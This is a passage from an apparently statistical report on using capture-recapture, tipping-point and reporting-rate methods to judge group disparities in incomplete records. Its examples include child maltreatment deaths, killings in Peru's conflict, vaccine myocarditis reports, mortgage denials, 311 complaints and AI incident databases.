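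The data fields meant to identify abuse were unreliable, so Sordello and Small read the police and coroners' narratives, which added 266 cases to the police list and 277 to the coroners' list. The three lists together contain 539 white and 429 Black children, a ratio of 1.256. This ratio compares counts, and white children greatly outnumber Black children in the United States, so it does not mean that white children were at higher risk.

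| Death certificate | Police report | Coroner's report | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 207 | 166 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 23 | 24 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 53 | 35 |
| Yes | No | No | 15 | 11 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 139 | 118 |
| No | Yes | No | 44 | 40 |
| No | No | Yes | 58 | 35 |
| No | No | No | unknown | unknown |

#### What a third list adds

Suppose an analyst had only the death certificates and the coroners' reports. For white children, the certificates list 298 cases, the coroners' reports list 457, and 260 appear in both. The two-source formula gives 298 × 457 ÷ 260, or about 524 cases. This is too low, because adding the police reports brings the total to 539. Cases on one of the first two lists must therefore be more likely to appear on the other.

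A third list also makes it possible to measure the link. Of the 534 children on the death-certificate list, 373 appear in both of the other lists, 47 in the police list only, 88 in the coroners' list only and 26 in neither. Because the certificates supply the last of these numbers, the analyst can calculate the odds ratio between police and coroners:

> (373 × 26) ÷ (47 × 88) ≈ 2.3

To estimate how many children all three lists missed, the analyst assumes that police and coroners are linked equally strongly among children who are not on the certificate list. For white children, the odds ratio on the certificate list is about 2.55. Outside that list, 139 white children appear in both other lists, 44 in the police list only and 58 in the coroners' list only. The number in none is therefore

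> 2.55 × 44 × 58 ÷ 139 ≈ 47

The same calculation gives 26 for Black children. The totals are then 586 and 455, a ratio of 1.288. Sordello and Small obtained the same figures from a standard three-list model, with a 95 percent interval of 1.16 to 1.43 for the ratio.

#### The model for comparing groups

Estimating each group separately uses up all the data on the totals and the links between lists. Sordello and Small saved information by assuming that the links are equally strong for Black and white children. In their model, the chance that a list records a case depends on three things:

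> log-odds of being recorded = capture strength of the list + links with the other lists + group difference

The capture strength describes how completely a list covers Black children. The links raise or lower the chance that a list records a child who is already on another list. The group difference, which applies only to white children, is zero if the lists cover both groups equally and negative if they cover white children less well.

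The model has nine unknowns: three capture strengths, three links between lists, one group difference and an expected total for each of the two groups. The table has 14 counts, which is enough to estimate all nine. Each pair of lists is positively linked, with estimated odds ratios of 1.8 for certificates and police, 2.6 for certificates and coroners, and 2.3 for police and coroners.

The estimated group difference is −0.033, which means that each list's odds of recording a child were about 3 percent lower for white children than for Black children. If there were no difference, chance would produce estimates between about −0.20 and 0.19 in 95 percent of samples. Sordello and Small therefore found no evidence of unequal coverage. The model estimates that the lists missed 41 white and 30 Black children. Correcting for these omissions raises the ratio only slightly, from 1.256 to 1.264.

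This null result is more informative than the one for police killings. Sordello and Small regard group differences from about −0.2 to 0.2 as plausible. At those extremes, the three lists together would miss 4.6 or 9.3 percent of white cases, compared with about 6.5 percent of Black cases. If the model is right, a difference in coverage within this range would make the recorded ratio wrong by no more than about 3 percent.

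The test was only moderately sensitive. The spread of chance results implies an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 32 percent in the odds of being recorded, close to the limit in the simulations described earlier. The possible error in the ratio is small mainly because the lists together covered a large share of cases. In simulations with one, three and five lists, Sordello and Small found that the same group difference distorted the recorded ratio less as the number of lists grew, because fewer cases were missing from every list.

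Estimating one racial difference for all lists can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. When Sordello and Small estimated a separate difference for each of the three lists, the odds of being recorded by police were about 21 percent lower for white children than for Black children, while the odds of being recorded by a coroner were about 16 percent higher. The three differences did not vary significantly (p = 0.17), so Sordello and Small kept the model with a single difference. An analyst using only the police reports would have reason to look further.

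#### What three lists still cannot show

The estimate of 47 missing white children assumes that police and coroner reports are linked equally strongly for deaths on and off the certificate list. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption three-way dependence. It could arise if police and coroners worked together more closely on deaths that produced no certificate of maltreatment. Checking for it requires the number of children on none of the lists, which the table doesn't include.

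If the link were twice as strong among white children off the certificate list as among those on it, about 94 white children would be missing, and the ratio of white to Black cases would be 1.39. If this were true of Black children instead, the ratio would be 1.22. The counts in the table would be the same in either case. A fourth list would allow the analyst to estimate three-way dependence, but only by assuming no four-way dependence.

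Adding more lists does not help count deaths that cannot appear on any of them. Sordello and Small built all three lists from deaths already in one surveillance system, which collects homicides, suicides, accidental firearm deaths, deaths of undetermined intent and killings by police. If a doctor accepts that a beaten child died from a fall, the death is recorded as an accidental fall and never enters the system, so the system's police and coroners' reports cannot correct the mistake.

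The hidden share could differ by race. If doctors and investigators mistook 10 percent of white maltreatment deaths for accidents or illness but only 5 percent of Black ones, the true ratio would be 1.264 × 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.33. That error of nearly 6 percent is about twice the largest error that unequal coverage by the three lists could plausibly cause. The study is good evidence that the three types of document identify maltreatment about equally well for Black and white children once a death is in the system, but it provides no evidence on whether maltreatment deaths in the two groups are equally likely to enter the system.

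### A disputed comparison in Peru

In both American studies, at least one source or combination of sources was nearly complete, so estimation could change the totals only slightly. The records of Peru's internal conflict were much less complete. Between 1980 and 2000, the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, fought the Peruvian state, and both sides killed thousands of civilians. The sources covered the two groups being compared, the victims of each side, very unevenly.

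*Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) lists the deaths recorded by three sources. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission recorded 9,034 deaths attributed to the Shining Path and 6,056 attributed to the state. The human rights group COMISEDH recorded 78 and 2,933, and the government's ombudsman recorded 198 and 3,620. An analyst could therefore have concluded from the commission's records that the Shining Path killed more people than the state, or from COMISEDH's that the state killed more than 30 times as many as the Shining Path.

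In 2003, Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission merged six lists and found 21,951 different victims. The merged data included 9,336 deaths attributed to the Shining Path and, by subtraction, about 9,600 attributed to the state, so the recorded totals were nearly equal. Using capture-recapture, the commission's statisticians estimated 31,331 deaths for the Shining Path and 20,458 for the state, a ratio of about 1.5. The commission's *Final Report* gives 69,280 as the most probable total for all perpetrators.

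In most regions, lists other than the commission's own included so few of the Shining Path's victims that the overlap was too small to use. The statisticians therefore estimated the deaths caused by both sides combined and subtracted a separate estimate of those caused by the state. Any error in either estimate affected the result for the Shining Path. The combined estimate was especially doubtful because it pooled two groups of victims with very different chances of appearing on each list.

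#### The challenge and the new data

The economist Silvio Rendón objected to the subtraction. He estimated killings by the Shining Path directly in the few regions with enough overlap, then extended the results to the rest of the country. His estimate was 15,089 deaths, less than half the commission's figure. Compared with the commission's estimate of 20,458 deaths caused by the state, this would mean that the state killed more people than the Shining Path, reversing the commission's finding.

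Rendón's method has a selection problem. A large overlap between lists leads to a low estimated total, so regions with enough overlap to analyse tend to have low estimates. Extending those estimates to the whole country can make the national total too low.

A further list provided a stronger check on Rendón's estimate. A Peruvian ministry compiled the names of 20,468 victims between 2001 and 2006, and Manrique-Vallier and colleagues reconstructed this list from published documents and matched it to the others. It attributed 12,442 deaths to the Shining Path, 8,352 of which were not on the other lists. These additions raised the number of recorded Shining Path victims to 17,687, which is more than Rendón's estimate of the total. His estimate is therefore too low unless many of the matches or attributions are wrong.

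The new list also allows a direct estimate. The older lists held 9,336 of the Shining Path's victims, the ministry's list held 12,442, and 4,090 were in both. The two-source formula gives about 28,400 deaths caused by the Shining Path and roughly 21,000 caused by the state. These estimates support the direction of the commission's result. However, a government ministry compiled the new list, and some relatives may have been more willing to tell officials about killings by guerrillas than about killings by soldiers.

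#### How the method affected the answer

Manrique-Vallier and colleagues used a more flexible model, in which each victim belongs to one of several unobserved classes. The lists are independent within each class, but victims in different classes can have very different chances of appearing on each list. This suits the Peruvian records, where the victims most likely to appear on the commission's list were often the least likely to appear on a human rights group's list.

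Even with this model, the comparison depended on whether the researchers accounted for region. When they separated victims only by perpetrator, they estimated that the state had killed 33,840 people, more than the Shining Path. When they also divided the country into 12 regions, the estimate for the state fell to 17,621, while the estimate for the Shining Path stayed close to 29,900. Pooling the regions had distorted the result because the lists covered the state's victims much more completely in some places than in others.

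To prevent anyone from choosing regions that produced a preferred answer, two of the researchers ran the calculations and kept the results from the third, who subdivided the regions using only knowledge of the conflict. The final 26 regions gave estimates of 18,079 deaths attributed to the state and 29,791 to the Shining Path, close to the earlier figures. Ball had also led the 2003 study, so this work is not an independent check on it, but anyone can compare its estimates with the names on the new list.

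The comparison is also uncertain because many records do not identify the perpetrator. With 26 regions, the model estimated 9,881 deaths by unidentified perpetrators, and the Shining Path's total would still be higher than the state's even if the state had committed all of them. With 12 regions, the estimate was 14,262, which would be enough to put the state ahead. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues considered both figures unreliable, so they extended the model to estimate the missing perpetrators and the missing deaths together. They recommended a conservative total of 58,234 deaths and a more liberal one of 65,958, and again found that the Shining Path had killed more people than the armed forces.

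*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* includes another analysis of the Peruvian data, which found that the Shining Path was responsible for more killings and the state for more disappearances. The estimated number of victims was higher for unidentified perpetrators than for either side, so the overall comparison depends heavily on who those perpetrators were.

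## How large a reporting gap would explain a disparity

Most databases hold too few incidents to prove that sources cover two groups equally. An analyst can instead calculate how unequal the coverage would have to be to produce the whole disparity, then judge whether a gap that large is plausible. The value at which a conclusion changes is called its tipping point. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues did something similar for killings in Peru, asking whether the state's total would exceed the Shining Path's if the state had committed every unattributed killing.

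With raw counts, the tipping point equals the observed ratio. If a database shows 1.375 times as many incidents for group A as for an equally exposed group B, the disparity would be fully explained if coverage of A were 1.375 times coverage of B. Raval's fraud cases suggest that gaps of this size are common in complaints, since coverage was about 2.6 times as high in zip codes with no Black residents as in entirely Black ones. A ratio of 1.375 in complaint data is therefore weak evidence of unequal harm. Fully explaining a ratio of 4 would require a larger gap than Raval's overall estimate, but not larger than the gap in the most extreme of the nine cases.

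### From a group's share of reports to its risk

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, apply this reasoning to systems that let people report bad experiences, such as a portal for applicants rejected by a lender's algorithm. They assume that the analyst knows each group's share of everyone who dealt with the system. A group that makes up 20 percent of applicants but 35 percent of reports is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

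To connect this factor to harm, they define a report-to-incidence ratio, the chance that a member of a group files a report divided by the chance that a member suffers the harm. If every report were true and nobody reported twice, this would be the group's coverage. Because some people report without having suffered the harm, it can exceed 1. It follows from the definitions that

> share of reports ÷ share of applicants = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ population's report-to-incidence ratio)

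where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate in the whole population. Suppose the left side is at least β, and the analyst is willing to assume that the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the population's. Then

> relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In Dai and colleagues' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group's rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. If b reached 1.75, over-reporting alone could account for the group's share of reports.

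The average in this comparison includes the group itself, so the gap between the group and everyone else is wider than the gap between the group and the average. If a group makes up 20 percent of applicants and has 1.4 times the average risk, the other 80 percent have 0.9 times the average, and the group's risk is about 1.56 times theirs.

Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the group's absolute rate of harm:

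> harm rate ≥ (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

Here t is the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and f is the rate at which unharmed members report, each divided by the population's average reporting rate. The formula requires t to be larger than f. If β is 1.5, t is 2 and f is 1, at least half the group has suffered the harm.

### Checking reports as they arrive

A reporting system receives reports continuously, and its administrator will want to raise an alarm early. Repeating an ordinary significance test every week would produce far more false alarms than the nominal 5 percent, because each test is another chance for a false positive. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which allow for any number of checks.

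One of the paper's tests works like a gambler betting against the hypothesis that the group is over-represented by a factor of at most β. Suppose the group makes up 10 percent of users and β is 1.5, so the hypothesis allows it up to 15 percent of reports. At the largest bet the test allows, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.85 when a report comes from the group and by 0.85 when it comes from anyone else. If the group's true share of reports is 15 percent, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the gambler doesn't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the starting stake to 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. Reaching that level is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis.

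When the analyst tests many groups at once, the money must grow more before the test flags a group. With 29 groups and a 10 percent limit on the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them, it must grow 290-fold. Dai and colleagues found that this correction delays flagging only slightly. The analyst can also rerun the test on the same reports with higher values of β, without losing the guarantee, to help judge how severe the over-representation is. When two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test will usually flag the larger one sooner.

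The guarantee covers over-representation among reports and does not extend to harm itself. The basic version also treats reports as independent draws, so a campaign that prompts 50 members of one group to file reports on the same day could set off a false alarm.

#### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on historical reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by sex and age and started with β = 2, which assumes that unharmed members of any group report at no more than twice the population's average rate.

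The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. With β = 3, it flagged the men on 5 April, after 80 reports, and the boys on 15 May, after 302. Over-reporting could explain the men's result at β = 3 only if men in that age group filed at least three times as many reports per true case as the average vaccinated person. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk.

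The test might have given an earlier warning than the methods in use at the time, but the researchers had the benefit of hindsight. They already knew to look at myocarditis, and they had vaccination figures by age and by sex, which they multiplied together to estimate the size of each group.

#### Mortgage denials

The mortgage example is harder and more like an AI fairness dispute. Journalists at The Markup found racial disparities in US loan approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used applications to three of the largest lenders and counted a denial as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

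No one had filed reports about these decisions, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting among denied applicants. In the first, the reporting rate fell from 90 percent among applicants with healthy finances to 10 percent among those in the worst financial position. In the second, everyone reported. In the third, applicants with worse finances were more likely to report. Because the researchers had the full data, they could calculate the true b for each pattern and the true relative risk of the group the test flagged first. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 runs.

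| Who reports most | Largest true b | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All denied applicants equally | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test raised its alarm soonest when reports were the least reliable guide to harm, so a quick alarm is not a sign of severe harm. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test take at least ten times as long, and under the first pattern one run in 100 had still not stopped after 40,000 reports.

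The flagged groups had suffered more harm than average, but the β/b bound did not guarantee this. Dai and colleagues wanted to detect a relative risk of 1.2, so setting β = 1.8 assumes that b is at most 1.5. Under the third pattern, the true b reached 2.7 for one group, which lowers the bound to 1.8 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.67, and would allow that group to be safer than average. They also tried a simpler test with β = 1.6 under the same reporting pattern. It stopped after an average of 271 reports and flagged groups whose true relative risk averaged 1.05, below the 1.2 they wanted to detect.

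### Where a limit on over-reporting could come from

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to handle unequal reporting: take the reports as they are, assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ, or look for outside information, for example by verifying some of the reports. Verification can show how many reports from each group are false, but not how many harmed people never reported. To learn that, an administrator needs to find harms some other way, such as by checking a random sample of chat logs or loan files. Researchers have also developed methods for estimating reporting rates directly.

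Evidence from similar channels can at least suggest whether b is above or below 1. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of the people harmed and reports 0.39 times as often as the rest, as in Raval's estimate for entirely Black zip codes. The average reporting rate is then 0.878 of the majority's, so b is 1.14 for the majority and 0.44 for the minority. If the minority is still over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.2, its relative risk is 1.2 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.7. When a group that tends to under-report is still over-represented, the evidence of harm is stronger than the reports alone suggest. But a value of b from consumer fraud may not apply to a chatbot's feedback form.

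The framework applies to reports from individuals about one system. Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues of news events such as the AI Incident Database. A catalogue covers thousands of systems, so it has no single population of users with known shares for each group. Some entries also describe a policy instead of a person's experience. Dai, Raji and colleagues give the example of an entry about New Orleans police using banned face-recognition software, where the harm comes from the use of the system rather than a particular error. They knew of no public system in mainstream use that collects and aggregates individual reports about an AI system in the way they propose.

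### The tipping point with two sources

An analyst with two overlapping lists can calculate how much dependence between them would erase a disparity. In the earlier example, 27 percent of B's incidents were hidden and the test detected no problem. Group B had 44 incidents in both sources, 102 in the news only and 174 in complaints only. Assuming the sources were independent gave estimated totals of 1,000 for A and 723 for B, a ratio of 1.38.

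If the sources are linked for B alone, B's estimated total is 320 + 403 × the odds ratio. The disparity disappears when the odds ratio is about 1.7, which brings B's total to 1,000.

This odds ratio is easier to judge when converted back into coverage. The complaint data include 30 percent of the B incidents that appear in the news (44 of 146). If B has 1,000 incidents, the complaint data include 174 of the 854 that are not in the news, or 20 percent. For that total to be right, B's victims would have to be about 1.5 times as likely to complain when their case has made the news. That seems entirely possible if, say, a community group helps some victims both talk to journalists and file complaints.

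The result loses statistical significance much earlier. An odds ratio of only 1.05 for B brings the lower end of the 95 percent interval down to 1.

#### Presenting a grid

Sources may also be linked for A, so a single tipping point is not enough. The table shows the corrected ratio of A to B for several combinations of odds ratios.

| | B: 1 | B: 1.5 | B: 2 | B: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
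| A: 1.5 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 1.14 | 0.84 |
| A: 2 | 2.16 | 1.69 | 1.38 | 1.02 |
| A: 3 | 2.93 | 2.29 | 1.88 | 1.39 |

The ratio stays close to 1.38 if both groups have the same odds ratio, whatever its value. The disparity disappears only if B's odds ratio is about 1.5 to 1.7 times A's. If we assume only that both odds ratios lie between 1 and 2, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.89 to 2.16. If we can also justify assuming that the two differ by no more than 25 percent, the range narrows to between 1.19 and 1.62, before allowing for sampling error. Evidence that the sources work the same way for both groups is therefore more useful than evidence about how strongly the sources are linked.

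There is little evidence on how much such links vary between groups. In the child-maltreatment records, among children whose death certificates recorded maltreatment, the odds ratio between the police and coroners' lists was about 2.5 for white children and 2.2 for Black children. These odds ratios differ by a factor of 1.17, well short of 1.5, but the data are too sparse to exclude a factor of 3. In the 1980 census, dependence seems to have differed between men and women by a factor of four or more.

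The analyst should justify the range by explaining how the lists were compiled. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) does this for civilian deaths in Kosovo in 1999, using four lists with 4,400 victims. Its main analysis treats the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists as independent, because both organisations interviewed refugees over similar areas and neither tried to include or exclude the other's witnesses. This gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths. But Human Rights Watch chose some regions because of earlier reports of abuses, so any dependence between the two lists was more likely to be positive than negative. The paper therefore also considers odds ratios of about 1.1, 1.25 and 1.4, which give 10,534, 11,588 and 12,942 deaths, each with its own confidence interval. Readers can choose the odds ratio they find most credible.

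A positive link is also the natural assumption when the same people supply both sources. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* makes this point about French hospital doctors, who code diagnoses in hospital records and often also notify disease registers. A lawyer who files complaints for clients and then calls reporters would create the same kind of link between AI incident sources.

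With three or more lists, the analyst needs to vary only the link that can't be estimated from the data. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) provides confidence intervals that account for both sampling error and the range of values assumed for that link.

#### Two biases at once

*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) applies a tipping-point analysis to a racial disparity in police use of force, using data on New York stops of males aged 17 to 26 from 2003 to 2013. In comparable settings, officers used force on Black and Hispanic civilians about 2.3 percentage points more often than on white civilians.

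Two biases could distort that figure, in opposite directions. Police records include only encounters that led to a stop. If officers stopped minority civilians in situations where they would have let a white person walk on, the records omit the matching encounters with white people. None of those encounters involved force, so omitting them understates the gap. On the other hand, officers who use force readily may patrol areas where they meet more minority civilians. That would produce a gap even if no officer treated people differently by race.

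If officers do not discriminate in whom they stop, the result is no longer significant once officers in the same setting differ by a factor of 1.06 in their odds of meeting a minority civilian. If they discriminate as much as earlier research suggests, the factor has to be 1.33. Looking at either bias alone would have missed this interaction.

Leavitt and colleagues then used census data to test whether such differences could occur. When they limited the odds to what local populations allow, the tipping point rose only to about 1.37, which is the difference between a 50 percent and a 58 percent chance that the next person is from a minority. About 77 percent of encounters took place where the racial mix varied enough between blocks to permit differences of roughly this size. They call the finding of discrimination fragile but warn that this is not evidence that discrimination is absent. Even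 past the tipping point, most values in their confidence intervals imply more force against minority civilians.

AI incident data can also have several biases at once. If group A in the two-source example also uses the system 15 percent more than the analyst assumed, the odds ratio for B that erases the disparity falls from 1.7 to about 1.4.

### Are trends safer than levels?

Because stable biases cancel over time, Mengesha and colleagues consider trends more robust than levels. Their argument extends to disparities:

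> change in observed ratio = change in true ratio × change in coverage ratio

If the observed ratio of A to B rises from 1.2 to 1.5 while the coverage ratio stays the same, the true ratio has risen by 25 percent, even if nobody knows its level. An analyst can then report that harm to A is growing relative to harm to B without showing that A suffers more. B may have suffered far more at first, with the two groups now converging.

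Mengesha and colleagues add the condition that the measurement protocol stays fixed. For a disparity, coverage of each group may change, but both must change by the same factor. The tipping-point method also applies here. If coverage of B fell from 40 to 32 percent and coverage of A did not change, that would explain the whole rise from 1.2 to 1.5. The analyst can check for an event that might have caused the fall, such as the closure of a complaint line in B's main language.

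Some changes in coverage leave no such trace. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty among the features that make an incident likely to enter a database. If A's members adopted a product a year before B's, journalists may lose interest in A's cases while B's are still news. The observed ratio would then fall even if harm didn't change.

Reporting delays can also create a false trend. Suppose that 90 percent of A's recorded incidents reach the database within three months, but only 70 percent of B's. The ratio of A to B for the latest quarter will then be about 29 percent too high. Each quarter, the disparity will seem to have just widened, until late reports come in and the apparent increase disappears.

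*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found this kind of distortion in patient data. Delayed reporting changed estimated outcome rates by different amounts across racial groups, and the resulting errors in the disparities varied in size and direction. Predicting patients' race from their names and locations did not fix the problem, because the predictions were much more accurate for some groups than for others.

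Mengesha and colleagues' tool waits three months before counting a period, which helps only if most reports arrive by then. A safer approach is to compare periods at the same age, for example by counting only incidents that entered the database within six months of happening. This still fails if reporting delays change for one group.

### Publishing an uncertain disparity or withholding it

The plausible range will often include 1, and the analyst must then decide whether to publish anything. The vaccine example shows that publishing nothing can do harm. Early case studies had alerted doctors to myocarditis, but analysts did not confirm until later that young men were at greatest risk. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that breaking down incoming reports by age and sex could have identified the group sooner. A warning in spring 2021 would have been useful even with wide bounds.

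They also argue that institutions respond to aggregated figures in a way they don't respond to individual stories. Mozilla's RegretsReporter project collected data from volunteers about YouTube recommendations they regretted watching, and found that people outside the English-speaking world fared worst. Although the volunteers were not a random sample, YouTube responded publicly. It never said whether it changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, which gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

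Withholding results with wide bounds also affects groups unequally, because the bounds are widest for the groups with the fewest recorded incidents. These are the groups whose harms the sources are most likely to miss.

One argument for withholding an estimate is that people may misuse it. A journalist or a lawyer may quote the 1.38 without its range, and a company may face an accusation that rests on an assumption about odds ratios. The mortgage simulation shows that such errors can happen, since one test flagged groups with almost no excess risk. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* argues that researchers should produce no estimate if they can't find an assumption that suits their data. Mengesha and colleagues likewise tell analysts to abstain when the plausible values for a harm span more than two orders of magnitude, or when a database holds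 fewer than three matching incidents in either period.

These rules forbid an unsupported estimate, but an analyst can still publish the counts, the overlap and the tipping point without offering a corrected ratio as the answer. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it shows where data are missing. In the example above, the analyst would report that the records show 38 percent more incidents for A, and that the excess would vanish if B's victims were 50 percent more likely to complain when their case had been in the news. A regulator could reasonably open an inquiry on that basis, but not impose a fine. Sun and colleagues similarly argue for ranges, because a wide interval based on an assumption people accept is more credible than a precise figure based on one they reject.

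If the range runs from 0.65 to 2.93, as in the full grid, a headline figure would mislead more than inform, and the analyst should say only that the records can't settle the question.

Publishing results can also change the data. Dai, Raji and colleagues ask whether seeing that others have reported a problem makes people more likely to report it themselves, and whether this could create feedback loops. If a published disparity prompts more of group A's victims to report, A's share of reports will rise with no change in harm, and a value of b that was defensible before publication will then be too low. An administrator who releases interim results should record the release dates so that later analysts can test the reports from before and after separately.

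## Measuring reporting rates directly

The tipping point is how unequal coverage would have to be to explain a disparity, so analysts still need to measure how unequal it is. Researchers have tried to measure reporting rates using repeat reports of the same problem, models of who is at risk, and random samples they checked themselves. These methods don't require two existing independent lists, or a full list of victims like the one Raval had for the fraud cases, but they rest on other assumptions, some of which fit AI harms badly.

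### Repeat reports of the same problem

New York residents can report dangerous street trees to the city's 311 service. A neighbourhood that sends in few reports may have few dangerous trees, or residents who seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use duplicate reports to tell these explanations apart. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and the rate of further reports then shows how quickly residents report problems of that kind.

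Their model assumes that an incident begins at an unknown time and stays open until the city deals with it. While it is open, reports arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate, so the average wait for the first report is 1 ÷ rate. The analyst starts a clock at the first report and stops it when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed maximum such as 100 days. For a set of similar incidents,

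> reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time on the clock

If ten fallen trees each stay open for ten days after the first report and receive 20 further reports in total, the reporting rate is 0.2 per tree per day. At that rate, the first report of a similar tree comes five days after it falls, on average.

The end of the observation period may depend on reports that have already arrived, as when a third call prompts an inspection, but not on reports still to come. An analyst who ended the period just before each second report would always count zero duplicates. Liu and colleagues also prove that without duplicates, this kind of data can't be used to separate the rate of incidents from the rate of reporting.

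#### New York and Chicago

The New York data contain 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. City inspectors had marked which requests concerned the same problem, and 81,638 incidents remained after cleaning. Liu and colleagues adjusted for the type of problem, the size and condition of the tree, and the inspector's risk assessment. The table shows the average delays their model implies before a first report.

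| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents of some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as fast as residents of others. Reporting was faster in areas with more white residents, more graduates and higher incomes, but each association was modest. Neighbourhoods with a white share one standard deviation higher had a reporting rate about 6 percent higher.

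Counting duplicates without dividing by time would have made Manhattan's residents look the slowest to report, when they were the fastest. Manhattan had the fewest reports per incident of any borough (1.12, against 1.67 in Brooklyn) because the city inspected problems there after a median of about two days, compared with nearly nine in Brooklyn, which left less time for duplicates to arrive.

Chicago's data covered 949,352 requests to the city's transport and water departments from March 2019 to July 2022, and also showed large differences between neighbourhoods. As in New York, areas with more Black residents reported more slowly, but some other demographic patterns differed.

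Liu and colleagues checked their New York estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit the city on 4 August 2020, so they knew roughly when the damage had occurred. When they sorted the incidents into 30 bins by predicted reporting delay, the correlation between the bins' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For individual incidents, it was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing kinds of incidents than at predicting the delay for a single incident.

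To get from speed to coverage, an analyst also has to know how long a problem can be reported before it disappears:

> coverage = 1 − e^(−reporting rate × time open)

Suppose group A takes 10 days on average to report a problem and group B takes 20. If problems stay visible for 30 days, A reports 95 percent of them and B reports 78 percent, which would distort a comparison of counts by a factor of 1.22. If problems disappear after five days, A reports 39 percent and B reports 22 percent, and the factor rises to 1.78.

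#### Articles about AI incidents

AI incident databases also hold several reports per incident, but news articles may not be comparable to calls to 311. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which had 4,743 reports in total and between one and 58 each. They decided against using the number of reports to measure media attention because it often reflects the work of a single prolific submitter. One such submitter said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. An incident may therefore have 20 articles simply because the submitter had more time to search.

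An analyst could avoid this problem by collecting every article published within, say, 30 days of the first, but the articles would still not be independent. Two residents can report the same broken branch without knowing of each other, but newspapers reprint agency stories and follow up their competitors' scoops. Forty papers that carry the same agency story amount to one report, and removing the copies does not remove a prominent story's influence on other editors.

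Liu and colleagues also warn that the method suits public incidents, which different people can come across separately, and does not easily handle private ones. Many AI harms are private. Usually only the applicant sees a loan refusal, and only the user sees an abusive conversation with a chatbot. Like the two-source test, the method misses any difference between the groups' hidden shares.

The method could work for faults that many people encounter separately, such as a driverless car that blocks a junction. Liu and colleagues suggest also applying it to software bug reports. An AI company might compare how quickly speakers of different languages report a fault that a single update introduced for all of them. The company would know when the fault began, as the researchers did with the storm, so it could measure the delays directly.

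### Models that assume equal risk

Hospitals record only about a quarter of the cases of intimate partner violence they see, and the share varies by race. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, present a method for estimating how much more common such a condition is in one group than another, even when nobody knows how common it is in either. They assume that

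> chance of a recorded diagnosis = chance of having the condition, given the symptoms × chance that a true case in that group gets a diagnosis

The middle term depends only on symptoms and the last only on the group. The table gives an invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with high-risk injuries | 10% | 20% |
| High-risk visits with a recorded diagnosis | 6% | 3% |
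| Other visits with a recorded diagnosis | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| All visits with a recorded diagnosis | 1.14% | 0.84% |

Partner violence is about 1.47 times as common in B as in A, although the recorded rates suggest that it is less common in B. In both groups, a high-risk visit is ten times as likely as any other to end in a diagnosis, so the model gives high-risk visits a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.9 for A (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) and 2.8 for B (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1), and dividing 2.8 by 1.9 gives about 1.47. The analyst never learns whether the true risks are 20 and 2 percent or 40 and 4 percent, but the ratio of B to A is the same in both cases.

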